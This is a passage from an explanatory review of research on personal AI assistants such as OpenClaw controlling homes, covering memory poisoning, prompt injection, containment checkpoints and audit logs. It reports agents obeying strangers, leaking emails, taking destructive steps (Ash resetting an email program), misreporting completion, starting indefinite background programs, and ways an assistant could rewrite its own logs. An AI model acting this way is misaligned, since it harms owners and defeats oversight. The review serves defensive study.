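| Checklist, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |

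The checklist worked best, but only if the researchers loaded it at the start of every session. When they only installed it, the assistant didn't open it by itself and the protection nearly disappeared. An owner who installs a security skill and assumes it is working could be almost as exposed as before.

The added facts did surprisingly well compared with the principles, but they had an advantage in this test because they mentioned refunds, passport scans, medical records and most of the other things the scenarios targeted. An owner can't list every future danger so precisely. The checklist was more general, although one item warned about actions described as routine or usual, which is how the refund request was worded. Wang and colleagues don't report how often any of the three defences interrupted legitimate work.

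They did measure this for a fourth defence, file protection, which is another instruction in AGENTS.md. It tells the assistant to show its owner any change to its persistent files and wait for approval before writing it. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of legitimate changes that did so, such as recording a contact's details, fell from 100% to 13% on Sonnet 4.5, 10% on Opus 4.6 and less than 1% on the other two. The researchers conclude that safety and learning are in a basic trade-off, because an assistant learns by changing the same files that an attacker wants to change.

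The trade-off is real, but this result probably exaggerates it. Because the assistant had instructions to wait for approval, many of the "blocked" updates may have been pending only because the owner never answered. In ordinary use she could approve them, though she would have to answer more questions. She might also approve a malicious change, especially one that looks like a harmless note about a backup address.

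The models also had little information for distinguishing malicious messages from legitimate ones, because Wang and colleagues deliberately gave both the same structure and made both plausible. If two messages come through the same channel and look equally reasonable, even a very capable model may be unable to tell which one the owner sent. Keeping a record of where each claim came from would give the software a better basis for judging.

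### Remembering a claim without acting on it

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a system for OpenClaw. They first showed that outsiders can plant false entries without sending the assistant any instructions. Their attacker controlled only material that the assistant would read during a legitimate task, such as an email, a forum post or a marketplace listing. The material presented a false claim as a useful update, and the assistant often saved it. In one scenario, the claim was that copies of outgoing email should go to an extra address. When the owner later asked for an ordinary email, the assistant sent it correctly but with a hidden copy to the attacker, so the owner would have seen nothing wrong.

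Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials across four models. They succeeded in 97 of 120 trials (81%) on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 275 of 360 (76%) on GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus combined. The last three are the newest models in any of the experiments described here, and they show no clear improvement over Sonnet 4.6. The attacks differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so this experiment doesn't repeat the earlier test, and a later model would need a new test.

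ZoneClaw divides the assistant's memory into three zones: fixed rules, trusted information that may guide actions, and outside claims stored with their source. Of its four processes, the observer reads outside material and can write only to the zone for outside claims. The planner and executor handle the owner's requests without seeing that zone. The gatekeeper can move a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against the rules and what is already there. OpenClaw's own advice to use a separate "reader" agent follows a similar principle.

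With this design, the attacks succeeded in six of 480 trials, and the assistant completed the legitimate task in 458. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts in 30 of 30 trials and the malicious instruction in none of 30. The researchers then tried two attacks that assumed the attacker knew the design. One planted false evidence of approval, and the other split the claim into innocent-looking pieces. Each failed in all 15 trials.

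This is good evidence that an assistant can keep learning without letting every saved claim guide its actions. A genuine change that looks just like an attack is harder to handle. If the plumber's firm really does want all messages copied to a new address, nothing in trusted memory will confirm it, and the gatekeeper should probably leave the claim where it is until the owner decides. She would have to answer a question, but only about claims that could change what the assistant does.

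Ma and colleagues also enforce the separation by controlling which tools each process can use and what text it receives, not through the operating system's access controls. A malicious script running under the owner's account might therefore edit the trusted memory directly.

### Checking replies against the computer

The hidden email copies show that an owner can receive a satisfactory reply while something else goes wrong. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared replies with what actually happened more systematically. It gave OpenClaw, running on Linux, dangerous instructions such as stopping the computer's remote-login service or sending an access token to an unknown mailbox. For each case, the test software inspected the machine before and after the conversation. One language model judged the assistant's reply, and another judged the evidence from the machine. The software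 then restored the machine so that damage from one case couldn't affect the next.

Six models each ran 117 basic cases three times. Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40.6% of the dangerous operations and DeepSeek-v3.2 71.5%. If the assistant asked for confirmation, a simulated user said yes. Wang and colleagues would have counted a request for confirmation as a successful defence, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. An owner might reasonably want some of these operations on her own computer, so the result matters more to someone worried that another person might have her phone.

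In 8% to 10% of cases, the assistant's reply didn't match what had happened on the machine. In 4.6% to 6.0% of cases, the assistant reported success when nothing had changed. In another 2.9% to 4.8%, the operation had taken place but the reply didn't confirm it. Zhang and colleagues say that in these cases the assistant refused while the operation went ahead. But their scoring rules group refusals with replies that agreed without confirming completion, so the rate of outright refusals must be somewhat lower.

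Students who checked 351 of the automated judgements disagreed with 2% of those about the machine and 4% of those about the reply. The researchers argue that an error rate of 2% is too low to explain the mismatches, but a mistake about the reply can also create a false mismatch. Together the two kinds of error could account for up to about six percentage points, more than half of the reported mismatch rate. The paper documents individual examples, so mismatches do occur, but their frequency is much less certain.

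The researchers repeated the test on Hermes Agent, another open-source assistant. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 34% of the dangerous operations there, compared with 58% on OpenClaw, while Qwen3.6-plus carried out 76%, compared with 56% on OpenClaw. An owner therefore can't assume that a model that does well in one assistant will do well in another.

How an instruction arrived also made a large difference. On Hermes Agent, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 47% of the basic requests but fewer than 2% when the message claimed to be part of a security exercise or a debugging session. When a skill file gave a similar testing story, the rate rose to 65%. An explicit excuse seems to have made the model more cautious when it appeared in the chat but less cautious when it came from a skill file.

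Zhang and colleagues also tested a short instruction telling the assistant to state the concrete effect of each action before taking it, and to refuse if it was harmful. On OpenClaw, the instruction cut the rate from 40.6% to 10.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 71.5% to 18.2% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Like the checklist, it worked least well on requests to run code. Every test case was harmful, so an assistant that refused everything would have scored perfectly, and the test didn't measure how many useful requests such an instruction would block.

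### Two weeks in chat and email

Scripted tests find only the failures their designers anticipated. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead let twenty AI researchers interact freely with OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February. Six agents had their own virtual machines, Discord chat accounts and, in most cases, email accounts. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They could use any available tool and rewrite their own instructions.

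The agents obeyed most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests didn't look openly harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some information and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records, mostly of messages unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number in an email. When a researcher asked for the email, Jarvis supplied the whole text, including the number and bank details. A household assistant could make the same mistake by refusing to reveal an alarm code and then forwarding the message that contains it.

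OpenClaw is designed for one trusted owner, but the study put agents in chat rooms with many people who weren't their owners, which makes this obedience less surprising. A strict list of allowed senders would have blocked strangers on Discord, but it would have protected less against email, which the agents read and answered themselves.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she pressed it and twice approved a more drastic step, it reset the email program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the account on the provider's website, where Ash's owner could see it. The owner also lost the agent's email connection, which had taken a long time to set up.

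Ash accepted a destructive instruction from someone with no authority to give it. The requester's confirmations did not protect the owner, because the software never asked him. The completion report was also wrong, since resetting the local program had no effect on the provider's copy. Checking the account itself would have revealed this in a few seconds.

Other completion reports were more subtly misleading. After a researcher complained, Ash removed several researchers' names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone, but the names remained in the current conversation. When someone asked it to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would run indefinitely and reported that the setup was complete.

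Shapira and colleagues say they didn't try to estimate failure rates. Twenty people looked for ways to break the agents, and one success is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge an email. The study adds to the scripted tests by showing how failures combine. In one case, a missing tool, an insistent stranger and a false report together led to an owner losing his email connection.

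It also recorded that scheduled tasks often failed to run, even without an attacker. An update to OpenClaw during the study fixed part of this problem. Such a fault would have kept the assistant from letting the plumber in at three, as its owner had asked.

Vague requests are another everyday hazard. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, summarise an audit by Chen and colleagues of Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. The assistant's safety rate was 58.9% overall but zero when the user's intention was ambiguous. The summary doesn't give the number of ambiguous tests, so the zero could come from very few. Still, an assistant is likely to receive many more ambiguous requests from its owner, such as "lock up when he leaves", than messages from an attacker.

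## Physical devices: simulators and household test beds

Researchers who tested live assistants could restore a damaged computer after each run, and the refunds in their tests moved no real money. But relocking a front door doesn't undo the time it was unlocked. Household devices also serve everyone in the home. The owner's son can turn a bolt by hand while the assistant relies on an older reading, and a mistake with the heating can leave him cold even if he has never messaged the assistant.

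### The safe state depends on the hazard

A safe state is the condition a device should return to when the assistant, the hub or the network stops controlling it. A space heater should turn off, but the safe state of a front door depends on the danger. In *Weekly Update 518*, Hunt lists what he wants from a smart lock for a house: mains power, a door that stays locked in a power cut, local control without a cloud service, and a manual override in case of fire. A door can satisfy all of these if the inside handle always opens it. A hub that stores only "locked" or "unlocked" can't represent a door that stays locked from the outside but opens from the inside, so the lock's own mechanism has to provide this.

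The same problem arises with automations meant to protect people. ClawHub's *Smart Home* (2026) is a security review of a skill that contains only advice, not code. Its advice includes unlocking the doors when a smoke detector goes off and closing the main water valve when a sensor detects a leak. The review passes the skill but warns that one false trigger could affect access, safety or utilities, and it recommends manual overrides and physical keys. People inside don't need the doors unlocked for them if the inside handle always works. Unlocking the doors would help firefighters get in, but a faulty detector would also unlock an empty house.

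| Device | Main hazard | Safe state | Result of simply blocking further commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space heater | Fire | Off | A heater that is on stays on |
| Front door, from outside | Burglary | Locked | An unlocked door stays unlocked |
| Front door, from inside | Being trapped in a fire | Opens by hand | None, if the handle is mechanical |
| Water valve during a leak | Flooding | Closed | The water keeps running |
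| Stair light at night | A fall | On | The stairs may stay dark |

Permission policies and confirmation steps work by blocking commands. That is enough when the danger comes from a new action, such as unlocking a door, but not when a device is already in a dangerous state.

### Tests in a simulated home

Simulators let researchers try many commands without putting anyone at risk. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes that range from small apartments to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. One task is to dim every light above 80% brightness. Another is to start the vacuum cleaner and a bedroom fan at 2 p.m. each day if the kitchen is hotter than 35 degrees.

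For most tasks, software compares the final state of the home with the intended one. Devices unrelated to the task must stay unchanged, so a model fails if it switches off everything in the house to make sure the right lamp is off. For scheduled tasks, the software checks both the trigger and the resulting action. GPT-5 grades answers given in words, and its grades matched human reviewers' grades in 98% of 200 sampled cases. The simulator also rejects impossible commands, such as setting an air conditioner to 35 degrees when its maximum is 30.

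The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In one, the model received a summary of the home and answered in a single step. In the other, it looked up devices and sent commands one at a time, which is closer to how OpenClaw works. The table gives results for the step-by-step version.

| Model | Single commands | Several devices | Scheduled tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 84.4% | 64.0% | 85.2% |
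| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 81.2% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 78.0% | 49.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3% | 45.6% | 21.3% | 56.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57.3% | 23.6% | 42.0% | 52.1% |

Overall results across the two versions ranged from 45.9%, for Qwen3.5-4B answering in a single step, to 85.2%, for Gemini. Scheduling was the weakest area for most models, and no model exceeded 71% on it in either version. The plumber's visit depends on scheduling because it needs one action at a set time and another when a condition holds. Even Gemini failed about one task in seven, in homes where every device worked, though newer models may do better.

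Every simulated device works, because in the published device definitions a valid "turn on" command just sets the stored state to "on". No battery runs flat and no bolt jams. Checking only the final state also misses what happened along the way. In one task, the model has to "open and relock the stuck door lock" and do three other jobs. The published check covers a smart screen, a light and a fan, but not the lock. Adding the lock's final state wouldn't help much, because a door that was opened and relocked ends in the same state as one that nobody touched or one that stood unlocked for an hour. A test for locks therefore needs to record when the door was unlocked and for how long.

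### From the simulator to a real lamp

Even when the final state is the right thing to check, a command that passes in a simulator may fail on hardware. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated simulated commands in a home that ran Home Assistant and pointed a camera at the lights. Before each session, they checked that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from a dark one. If dusk or sunlight made this impossible, they discarded the session instead of counting it as agreement.

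In the main set of trials, a script sent commands to smart lights and checked the result after a short delay, in some trials only 0.05 seconds. The simulator, a different one from Midea's, passed all 240. The physical results depended on what counted as success:

| Test of success | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The state returned when the command completed was correct | 240 |
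| The hub reported the new state at the chosen moment | 20 |
| The camera saw the new state at the chosen moment | 42 |
| The lamp was in the right state once it had settled | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera were commands to switch a light off that were checked within a quarter of a second. When a language model, rather than a script, planned the actions, the camera recorded 12 failures in 32 trials, and every lamp again ended in the right state.

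A lamp can take a quarter of a second to go dark, so software that checks it only once, immediately after a command, can get a wrong answer even when nothing is broken. Garage doors and motorised bolts take longer, so an early check is more likely to find them still moving.

Some readings were wrong for much longer. When somebody switched on a television without using the hub, the hub continued to show it as off in every trial, for at least about 160 seconds in the two trials that allowed a clear measurement. An assistant that relied on the hub would have misinformed the owner. The hub also recorded 85 changes of state from a door sensor when opening and closing the door 20 times should have produced 40. An assistant that counted door movements to work out whether a visitor had left could therefore be wrong.

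Zhan and colleagues also explain why stale readings occur in some homes and not others. Some integrations, the software that connects the hub to a brand of device, change the reported state only after the device acknowledges the command. Others report success without waiting, in one case 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device changed. At two further sites, where the relays used acknowledgements, the researchers found no false reports in 200 trials. It is therefore useful for an owner to find out which kind of reporting each device uses.

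They also tried to predict which tests that passed in simulation would fail on hardware. A risk estimate built from earlier trials beat a cruder one in all eleven later sessions. But a simple table of each device's past delays beat that estimate in seven of the eight sessions in the second group. For a household, timing each device a few times is probably more useful than a general model of risk. Adding a second simulator didn't help, because its results matched the first's in every case where both gave one.

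### Asking an assistant to handle faults

Power, internet access and individual devices in a home can also fail, and an assistant might have to respond. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) used a language model to help write 50 test cases about such failures and checked them by hand. The cases cover ten kinds of problems, including power cuts, cloud outages, sensors that disagree, automations that stop halfway and threats to life. The reported results come from 25 of the cases.

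The researchers compared each model's proposed commands with a reference answer and calculated an F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect match and falls when the model omits a needed command or adds an unnecessary one. Scores on the failure cases ranged from 33% to 49% across six models and four ways of running them. The best model had scored 90% on ordinary requests involving several devices. This gap is only a rough guide to the effect of a fault, because the two sets of cases also differ in other ways. A sensible response also loses points if it differs from the reference. Even so, these scores do not justify letting an assistant deal with a fault unsupervised.

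Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that models that work in repeated steps are better suited to responding to failures than models that answer once. The evidence is weak because the scores mostly differed by a few points, and each had a margin of error between about 5 and 10 points.

The researchers also connected their agents to a working Home Assistant installation with several dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light. The agents could use only tools the researchers had written, with a temporary token that a user could revoke. The agents switched lights on and off and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked for information from restricted parts of the system, an agent tried to get it with the tools it had, but failed. This is modest evidence that restricting access outside the model can work.

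The researchers sensibly left out critical devices to reduce the risk, so the live installation provides no evidence about locks or heaters. The failure cases don't provide it either, because their scores measure proposed commands, not what happened in a home after a real fault.

### Stopping a false booking before it reaches the lamps

The most thorough physical test so far concerns false information that looks ordinary. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) used a group of language-model agents to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. A planning agent read the bookings, and other agents adjusted real lamps and posted announcements for each room. A separate assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. The lobby's lamps followed a fixed timetable that didn't use the calendar.

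In most runs, the researchers changed a booking as an agent read it. The change affected all three meeting rooms if that agent was the planner, or one room if it was the agent for that room. They tried six configurations, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Nothing in the calendar marked the booking as false, and the model that read it accepted it every time.

#### How the commands are held

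The agents have no credentials for the lamps. Each command goes to a checkpoint, which checks the agent's permission, writes the command in a journal and only then passes it to Home Assistant. The same software records what each agent has read.

When an alert identifies the false booking, a controller follows these records forward. If the planner read the booking and a room agent that controls a lamp read the plan, that agent's future lamp commands are suspect. Cancelling commands that are already waiting would achieve little. In related tests with scripted agents, only one of 76 preventable harmful actions existed when the alert arrived, and the agents would have produced the other 75 later.

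Airlock can respond with a full quarantine, which pauses every affected agent and blocks all its output, or with an "optimized cut," which blocks as little as possible. The optimized cut treats the system as a network in which possible actions link affected agents to devices. Each available block removes some of these links but would also interrupt some healthy work. The controller looks for the set of blocks that leaves no route from an affected agent to a protected device, with the least estimated interruption to healthy work.

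A block is useful only if it takes effect in time. By default, the controller counts a block against a particular command only if:

```
current time + 50 ms + 400 ms < earliest time the command could run
```

The 50 milliseconds allow for planning and the 400 for reaching the machine concerned. If a lamp command could run in 300 milliseconds, such a block might not stop it in time, so the controller also places a broader temporary hold on the affected agents. It releases the holds only after every machine has confirmed its blocks and the controller has read the journals up to that point. The checkpoint checks again just before a command runs, so a block that arrives while the command is waiting still applies.

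#### What it stopped, and what it cost

After the alert, the agents carried out 135 wrong actions without containment (96 lamp commands and 39 announcements) and none with either form of containment. The typical time from the alert to confirmed containment ranged from 0.16 to 0.55 seconds, depending on the model and where the fault entered.

That speed applies only after someone or something notices the problem. The researchers supplied the alert 20 seconds after an agent read the false booking, and told the system where the fault had started. Airlock has detectors for agents that exceed their permissions, but an agent acting on a plausible false booking stays within its permissions. In a home, the owner might notice the problem only when the door opened at the wrong time. Containment also doesn't undo earlier actions, such as unlocking a door. In a separate experiment with a desk lamp, a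 typical run without containment had already carried out seven wrong commands when a late alert arrived.

When the fault entered through the planner, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering any of the six questions. The optimized cut let it answer five correctly, all but the one about the room with the false booking. But keeping an assistant available isn't always a benefit. In the desk-lamp experiment, when the alert came late, the assistant had already stored the false schedule in its memory. The optimized cut protected the lamp, but the assistant still gave about 33 contaminated answers per run and no correct ones.

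When the fault reached only one room's agent, that room also lost service, receiving an average of 1.8 lamp commands per run, compared with 10 in normal operation. The other meeting rooms received all of their commands, and the lobby kept its timetable. Leaving a lamp as it was is harmless, but blocking a command to switch off a heater could be dangerous, so a household version should let through any command that moves a device to its safe state.

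The record-keeping added between 165 and 836 milliseconds to a short hand-off between agents, compared with 7 to 50 milliseconds in a simpler system based on Google's software for connecting agents. This delay hardly mattered in longer jobs, where total running times stayed within 8.5% of the simpler system's. It was a bigger problem in a large installation with 63 agents, where the journals arrived so late that only one run in 22 avoided harmful actions after the alert, although the controller never falsely declared the fault contained. A household is unlikely to need 63 agents, but a slow network could cause a similar, smaller delay.

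#### Comparing the journal with the lamps

Airlock works only if every lamp command passes through the checkpoint. To test this, Zhan and colleagues compared the checkpoint's journal with Home Assistant's history of the lamps. Across all 161 runs, the lamps changed state 1,870 times, and each change matched a command the checkpoint had approved. The typical delay between the two records was 0.77 seconds. None of the 704 commands the checkpoint held reached a lamp.

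This comparison is unusually good evidence, because most tests of safeguards rely on the safeguard's own records. If an agent had used a hidden route to the lamps, the comparison would have shown a lamp change with no matching approval. However, the researchers had planned a similar test in advance but couldn't settle it as planned, and made this comparison afterwards. It also relies on what Home Assistant reported, and the television in the SimVerity tests shows that a hub can be wrong for minutes. Finding an approval for every lamp change shows that no command bypassed the checkpoint, but not that every approved command worked or that the approvals were correct.

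SimVerity's four authors all worked on Airlock too, so the best hardware evidence here comes largely from one group. Another laboratory could repeat the comparison fairly cheaply with ordinary lamps.

### Limits that the assistant can't skip

These experiments put their controls outside the model, but many skills that people install to control a home don't. ClawHub's *Itsyhome Control* (2026) warns about a skill that can unlock doors and open garages without a documented approval step. The skill's instructions tell the assistant to carry out the action and then "confirm to user" what it did, which is too late to stop a door from being opened. The skill also works through an app that already has access to the home's devices, so the assistant gets the same access without its own credential.

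Other skills have related faults. One contains a script that requests confirmation before it operates locks, alarms and garage doors, but ClawHub found that the action can go ahead when nobody is at the keyboard to answer. Nobody normally would be when an assistant runs the script by itself. Another skill includes an instruction for the assistant not to add any validation or confirmation of its own, according to ClawHub. A third can call any Home Assistant service that its token allows, and ClawHub recommends restricting it to a list of safe devices and services.

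ClawHub's *SwitchBot OpenAPI* (2026) rates a skill "benign" with high confidence, while noting that its credentials can unlock doors and create passcodes. The rating means that the skill appears to do what it claims, so a skill that can open doors can still be rated favourably. ClawHub's *Home Assistant CLI* (2026) passes another skill and advises owners to require confirmation for locks, alarms and appliances. ClawHub also publishes a simpler check of the Itsyhome skill's code, which found no suspicious patterns. The scanner reads a skill's files without running them, so its warnings describe what the instructions permit but don't measure how often a door has opened by mistake.

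#### Put the limit in the device or hub

A rule in the hub applies to every skill the assistant uses, unless the skill can reach the device directly. A rule in the device still works when the hub has crashed. Zhan and colleagues point out that some smart locks check the position of their bolt and can relock on a 30-second timer. A heater connected to a smart plug has no comparable protection, because the plug can report that it is on but not that a curtain has fallen against the heater.

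The most useful limit for a heater is therefore one that works without the assistant, such as a thermostat and safety cut-off in the heater itself. A timer stored in the plug would add a second limit. If the assistant has to send a command to switch the heater off, a lost internet connection can leave the heater running all night. The Cedar rules described earlier can block the assistant from switching the heater on, but they can't make a crashed assistant switch it off.

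#### Read the state back after a command

The assistant should report what it has checked, not just that it sent a command. For the front door, the software could send "lock", wait longer than the bolt normally takes, and then read the bolt's position and a separate sensor on the door. It needs both readings because a bolt can extend while the door is ajar. Home Assistant's *Garage door* describes a similar check that a garage door is closed before another automation continues.

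A reading can also be out of date. According to Zhan and colleagues, Home Assistant polls some locks only every 30 seconds, so a reading taken immediately after a command may show the lock's state before the bolt moved. If no fresh reading arrives, the assistant should tell the owner that it doesn't know whether the door is locked. Whether to resend the command is a separate question, because repeating some commands can do harm.

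#### Limit how often a device can act

The door sensor produced 85 changes instead of 40, so an automation that reacted to every change would have run about twice as often as intended. A hub can limit the damage by ignoring signals repeated within a few seconds and by allowing, for example, one unlocking per approved visit. Limits on unlocking protect the household, but limits on locking should be looser, because refusing a fourth "lock" command in ten minutes could leave the door unlocked. None of these studies tested rate limits on household devices, so the right numbers would have to come from observing normal use.

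#### Leave people a way to take over

A resident needs to be able to open the door, close the valve or switch off the heater without a phone, an account or an internet connection. The assistant also has to avoid undoing what the resident did. If the son switches off a heater because it smells of burning, a scheduled job shouldn't switch it back on ten minutes later. The hub could keep any manual change to a dangerous device in place until somebody releases it. This only works if the hub detects the change, which it failed to do with the television, so a heater should also have a physical switch that no remote command can reverse.

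### From lamps to locks, heaters and vehicles

Almost all the physical evidence comes from lamps, with a few tests of televisions and door sensors. The locks in SMH-Bench exist only in software, and none of these studies tested an assistant with a real lock, heater or vehicle. Lamps suit researchers because they respond quickly and a mistake harms nobody. For the same reasons, tests with lamps miss the most important failures, such as a bolt that stops halfway or a heater that becomes more dangerous the longer it stays on in an empty room.

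A checkpoint like Airlock's that can hold a lamp command should probably be able to hold an unlock command too, since both are messages to the same hub. How a device behaves after a command is approved is much less certain. Researchers could study this without risk to a household by mounting a smart lock on a freestanding door and having an assistant try to lock it while they block the bolt, drain the battery or turn the handle by hand. For a heater, they could connect the smart plug to a harmless load and measure how long the power stays on after the gateway crashes.

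## Audit logs: reconstructing what the assistant did

An owner who comes home to an unlocked side door will want to know whether her assistant unlocked it, and why. She can work this out from an audit log, which should record who gave the instruction, what input the model received, what action it requested, which rule or person allowed that action, what ran, and what changed in the house.

Unlocking the front door for the plumber could produce this record:

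| Field | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Telegram message 4417 from account 208813375, 09:12 | Gateway's sender check |
| Trigger | Scheduled job 12, 14:55:00 | Scheduler |
| Model input | Fingerprint of the exact text, and where the full text is | Gateway |
| Request | Call 7f3: unlock, front door | Gateway |
| Rule | Front door, Tuesday 14:50–15:30: ask the owner | Permission policy |
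| Approval | Owner, 14:57:20, one use, expires 15:30 | Approval app |
| Command | Sent 14:57:21, accepted 14:57:22 | Home-automation hub |
| Effect | Bolt open 14:57:27, door open 14:58:40 | Lock and door sensor |

None of these values comes from the model's description of events. The software should write the first six fields before it sends the command and the last two afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, the owner can still see that an approved unlocking may have gone ahead. Without the origin field, a door opened by a scheduled job would seem to have opened at nobody's request.

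### Why the chat is not enough

The chat thread shows very little of what the assistant did. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found that with models such as Gemini, OpenClaw's code sends only the final text to the chat, not the tool calls. Most messaging apps also let people edit or delete messages, including the one that started the incident.

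Asking the assistant what happened is no more reliable. In both the reports of damaged files and the LITMUS tests, some assistants gave false accounts of their own actions. When the owner asks why the door opened, the model writes a new explanation from the text currently in its context. If compaction has removed the relevant part, the explanation may be a plausible guess.

### Making changes to the log visible

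A log is little use if an intruder, or the assistant itself, can alter it without anyone noticing. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new entry:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
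```

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Text after a rewrite | Fingerprint after a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:57 front door unlocked | 8c41 | Unchanged | 8c41 |
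| 2 | 15:12 side door unlocked | 27fe | 15:12 hall light on | 51d3 |
| 3 | 15:41 front door locked | b90a | Unchanged | e642 |

If an intruder changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who checks the chain will calculate the fingerprint 51d3 where the log has 27fe. If the intruder also replaces 27fe with 51d3, the check fails at entry 3, because that entry's fingerprint, b90a, was calculated from 27fe. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain at entry 3.

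But the hash function isn't secret, so someone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the rewritten chain will pass every check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, since entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. An assistant that can run any command under its owner's account could do both.

The owner therefore needs a copy that the assistant can't write to. If a second computer received the fingerprint b90a at 15:41, a log that ends in e642 must have changed since then. The original text of entry 2 can't be recovered from the fingerprint, so the second computer should also hold the entries. An online storage account could replace the second computer, as long as the gateway's credential can add records but not change or delete them. The gateway should send copies quickly, because they don't protect against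 changes made before they were sent. The owner still needs a copy if the log is digitally signed with a key kept on the gateway, because the assistant could use that key to sign the rewritten log.

Some designs restrict the database instead. *Audit log*, a design page for another agent project, describes a database that lets the application add records but not update or delete them. This would stop a misled assistant that has only the application's account from changing the log, but not somebody with the database administrator's password.

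A hash chain also can't show that the log is complete. If a malicious script sends "unlock" straight to the hub, the assistant's log may have no entry for it and still pass every check. The owner can find the missing command only by comparing the log with the hub's own history, as Airlock did with its lamps.

### What OpenClaw keeps, and for how long

OpenClaw spreads its records over several places. The periods below are the current defaults.

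| Record | Contents | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Conversation, tool calls, compaction summaries | Inactive chats go to an archive after 30 days, isolated scheduled runs go after 24 hours |
| Audit ledger | Time, agent, tool name and outcome | 30 days, up to 100,000 rows |
| Approvals | Each decision and its reason code | 30 days |
| Schedule history | How each run ended | 7 days, up to 2,000 rows per job |
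| Log files | Errors, web addresses, summaries of tool use | 100 MB per file, plus up to five older files |

The transcript is the fullest of these. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, it is stored in a database file on the gateway's computer, and the software adds entries without rewriting earlier ones. OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* gives a target of 10 GB per agent. Above that, the software starts removing the oldest archives.

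If the unlocking for the plumber's visit runs as an isolated scheduled job, the 24-hour limit means that its most detailed record is removed first, although a compressed archive may survive. An owner who discovers a theft after a week away may therefore have to rely on the audit ledger.

She could not learn from that ledger which door the assistant opened. OpenClaw's *Audit history* explains that the ledger never stores tool arguments, results or message text, so a row might show only that the command tool ran at 14:57 and succeeded. The approval display also omits the command. She would have needed to turn on the execution identity setting to connect an approval to the exact run it allowed. That setting and message records are both off by default.

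The ledger can also miss events, because the software may lose rows if the ledger's queue fills up or the gateway crashes. According to the documentation, "Absence of a row proves nothing." The software lets the assistant keep acting when this happens, which is sensible for a hall light. For a front door, it could refuse to unlock until it has written the first part of the record. It could still let the assistant close a water valve during a leak, even without a record.

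OpenClaw's documentation describes the audit log as numbered rows in an ordinary database file, not a hash chain. If the sandbox is off, a manipulated assistant could probably edit this file. For a complete archive, OpenClaw recommends exporting to an external system through OpenTelemetry, a standard way of sending a program's records to another machine. Few household owners will set that up, but copying the database to a second computer every hour would be a reasonable start.

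#### Masking secrets

By default, OpenClaw masks passwords and access keys before it writes them to log files or transcripts. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway logging*, it leaves the first six and last four characters visible if the secret has 18 or more, and replaces a shorter secret with three asterisks. The owner can tell from the visible characters which long key leaked and needs replacing.

The masking matches patterns, such as the prefixes that well-known companies put on their keys. "The alarm code is 4821" fits none of the listed patterns, so it would probably go into the transcript as written. An owner can add patterns to catch such phrases.

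### What investigators could reconstruct

Gruber and Hilgert describe their work as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They installed a February version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out several actions, and saved an image of the disk after each one. Comparing successive images showed which files each action had created or changed. They also read the program's source code and compared what they recovered with what they had typed.

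An investigator could use the transcript to trace much of a sequence of actions, from the owner's message to the command and its output. Each Telegram message came with the sender's name, account number and time. Each tool call had an identifier and its full arguments, and the result carried the same identifier, often with an exit code that showed whether the command had failed. The separate log files listed the same calls, so a call that appeared only there suggested that somebody had tampered with the transcript. However, that version of the software deleted log files after 24 hours, which left little time to compare the two.

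The model's input was harder to recover because OpenClaw did not store the complete text it sent to the model, and the memory files could have changed by the time an investigator read them. The transcript includes the changes an assistant makes with its file tools, but not those its owner makes in a text editor. A complete transcript might therefore have shown whether the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh wrote the combative lines in its own persona file. In Summer Yue's case, the transcript should contain the summary from the compaction she blamed, so anyone with the file could check whether the summary included her request to wait.

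The model's reasons are even less certain. Some companies return only a summary of its reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research in which models left out information that had influenced their answers. Repeating a request doesn't settle the question either. When they asked for the same reminder again, the assistant sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

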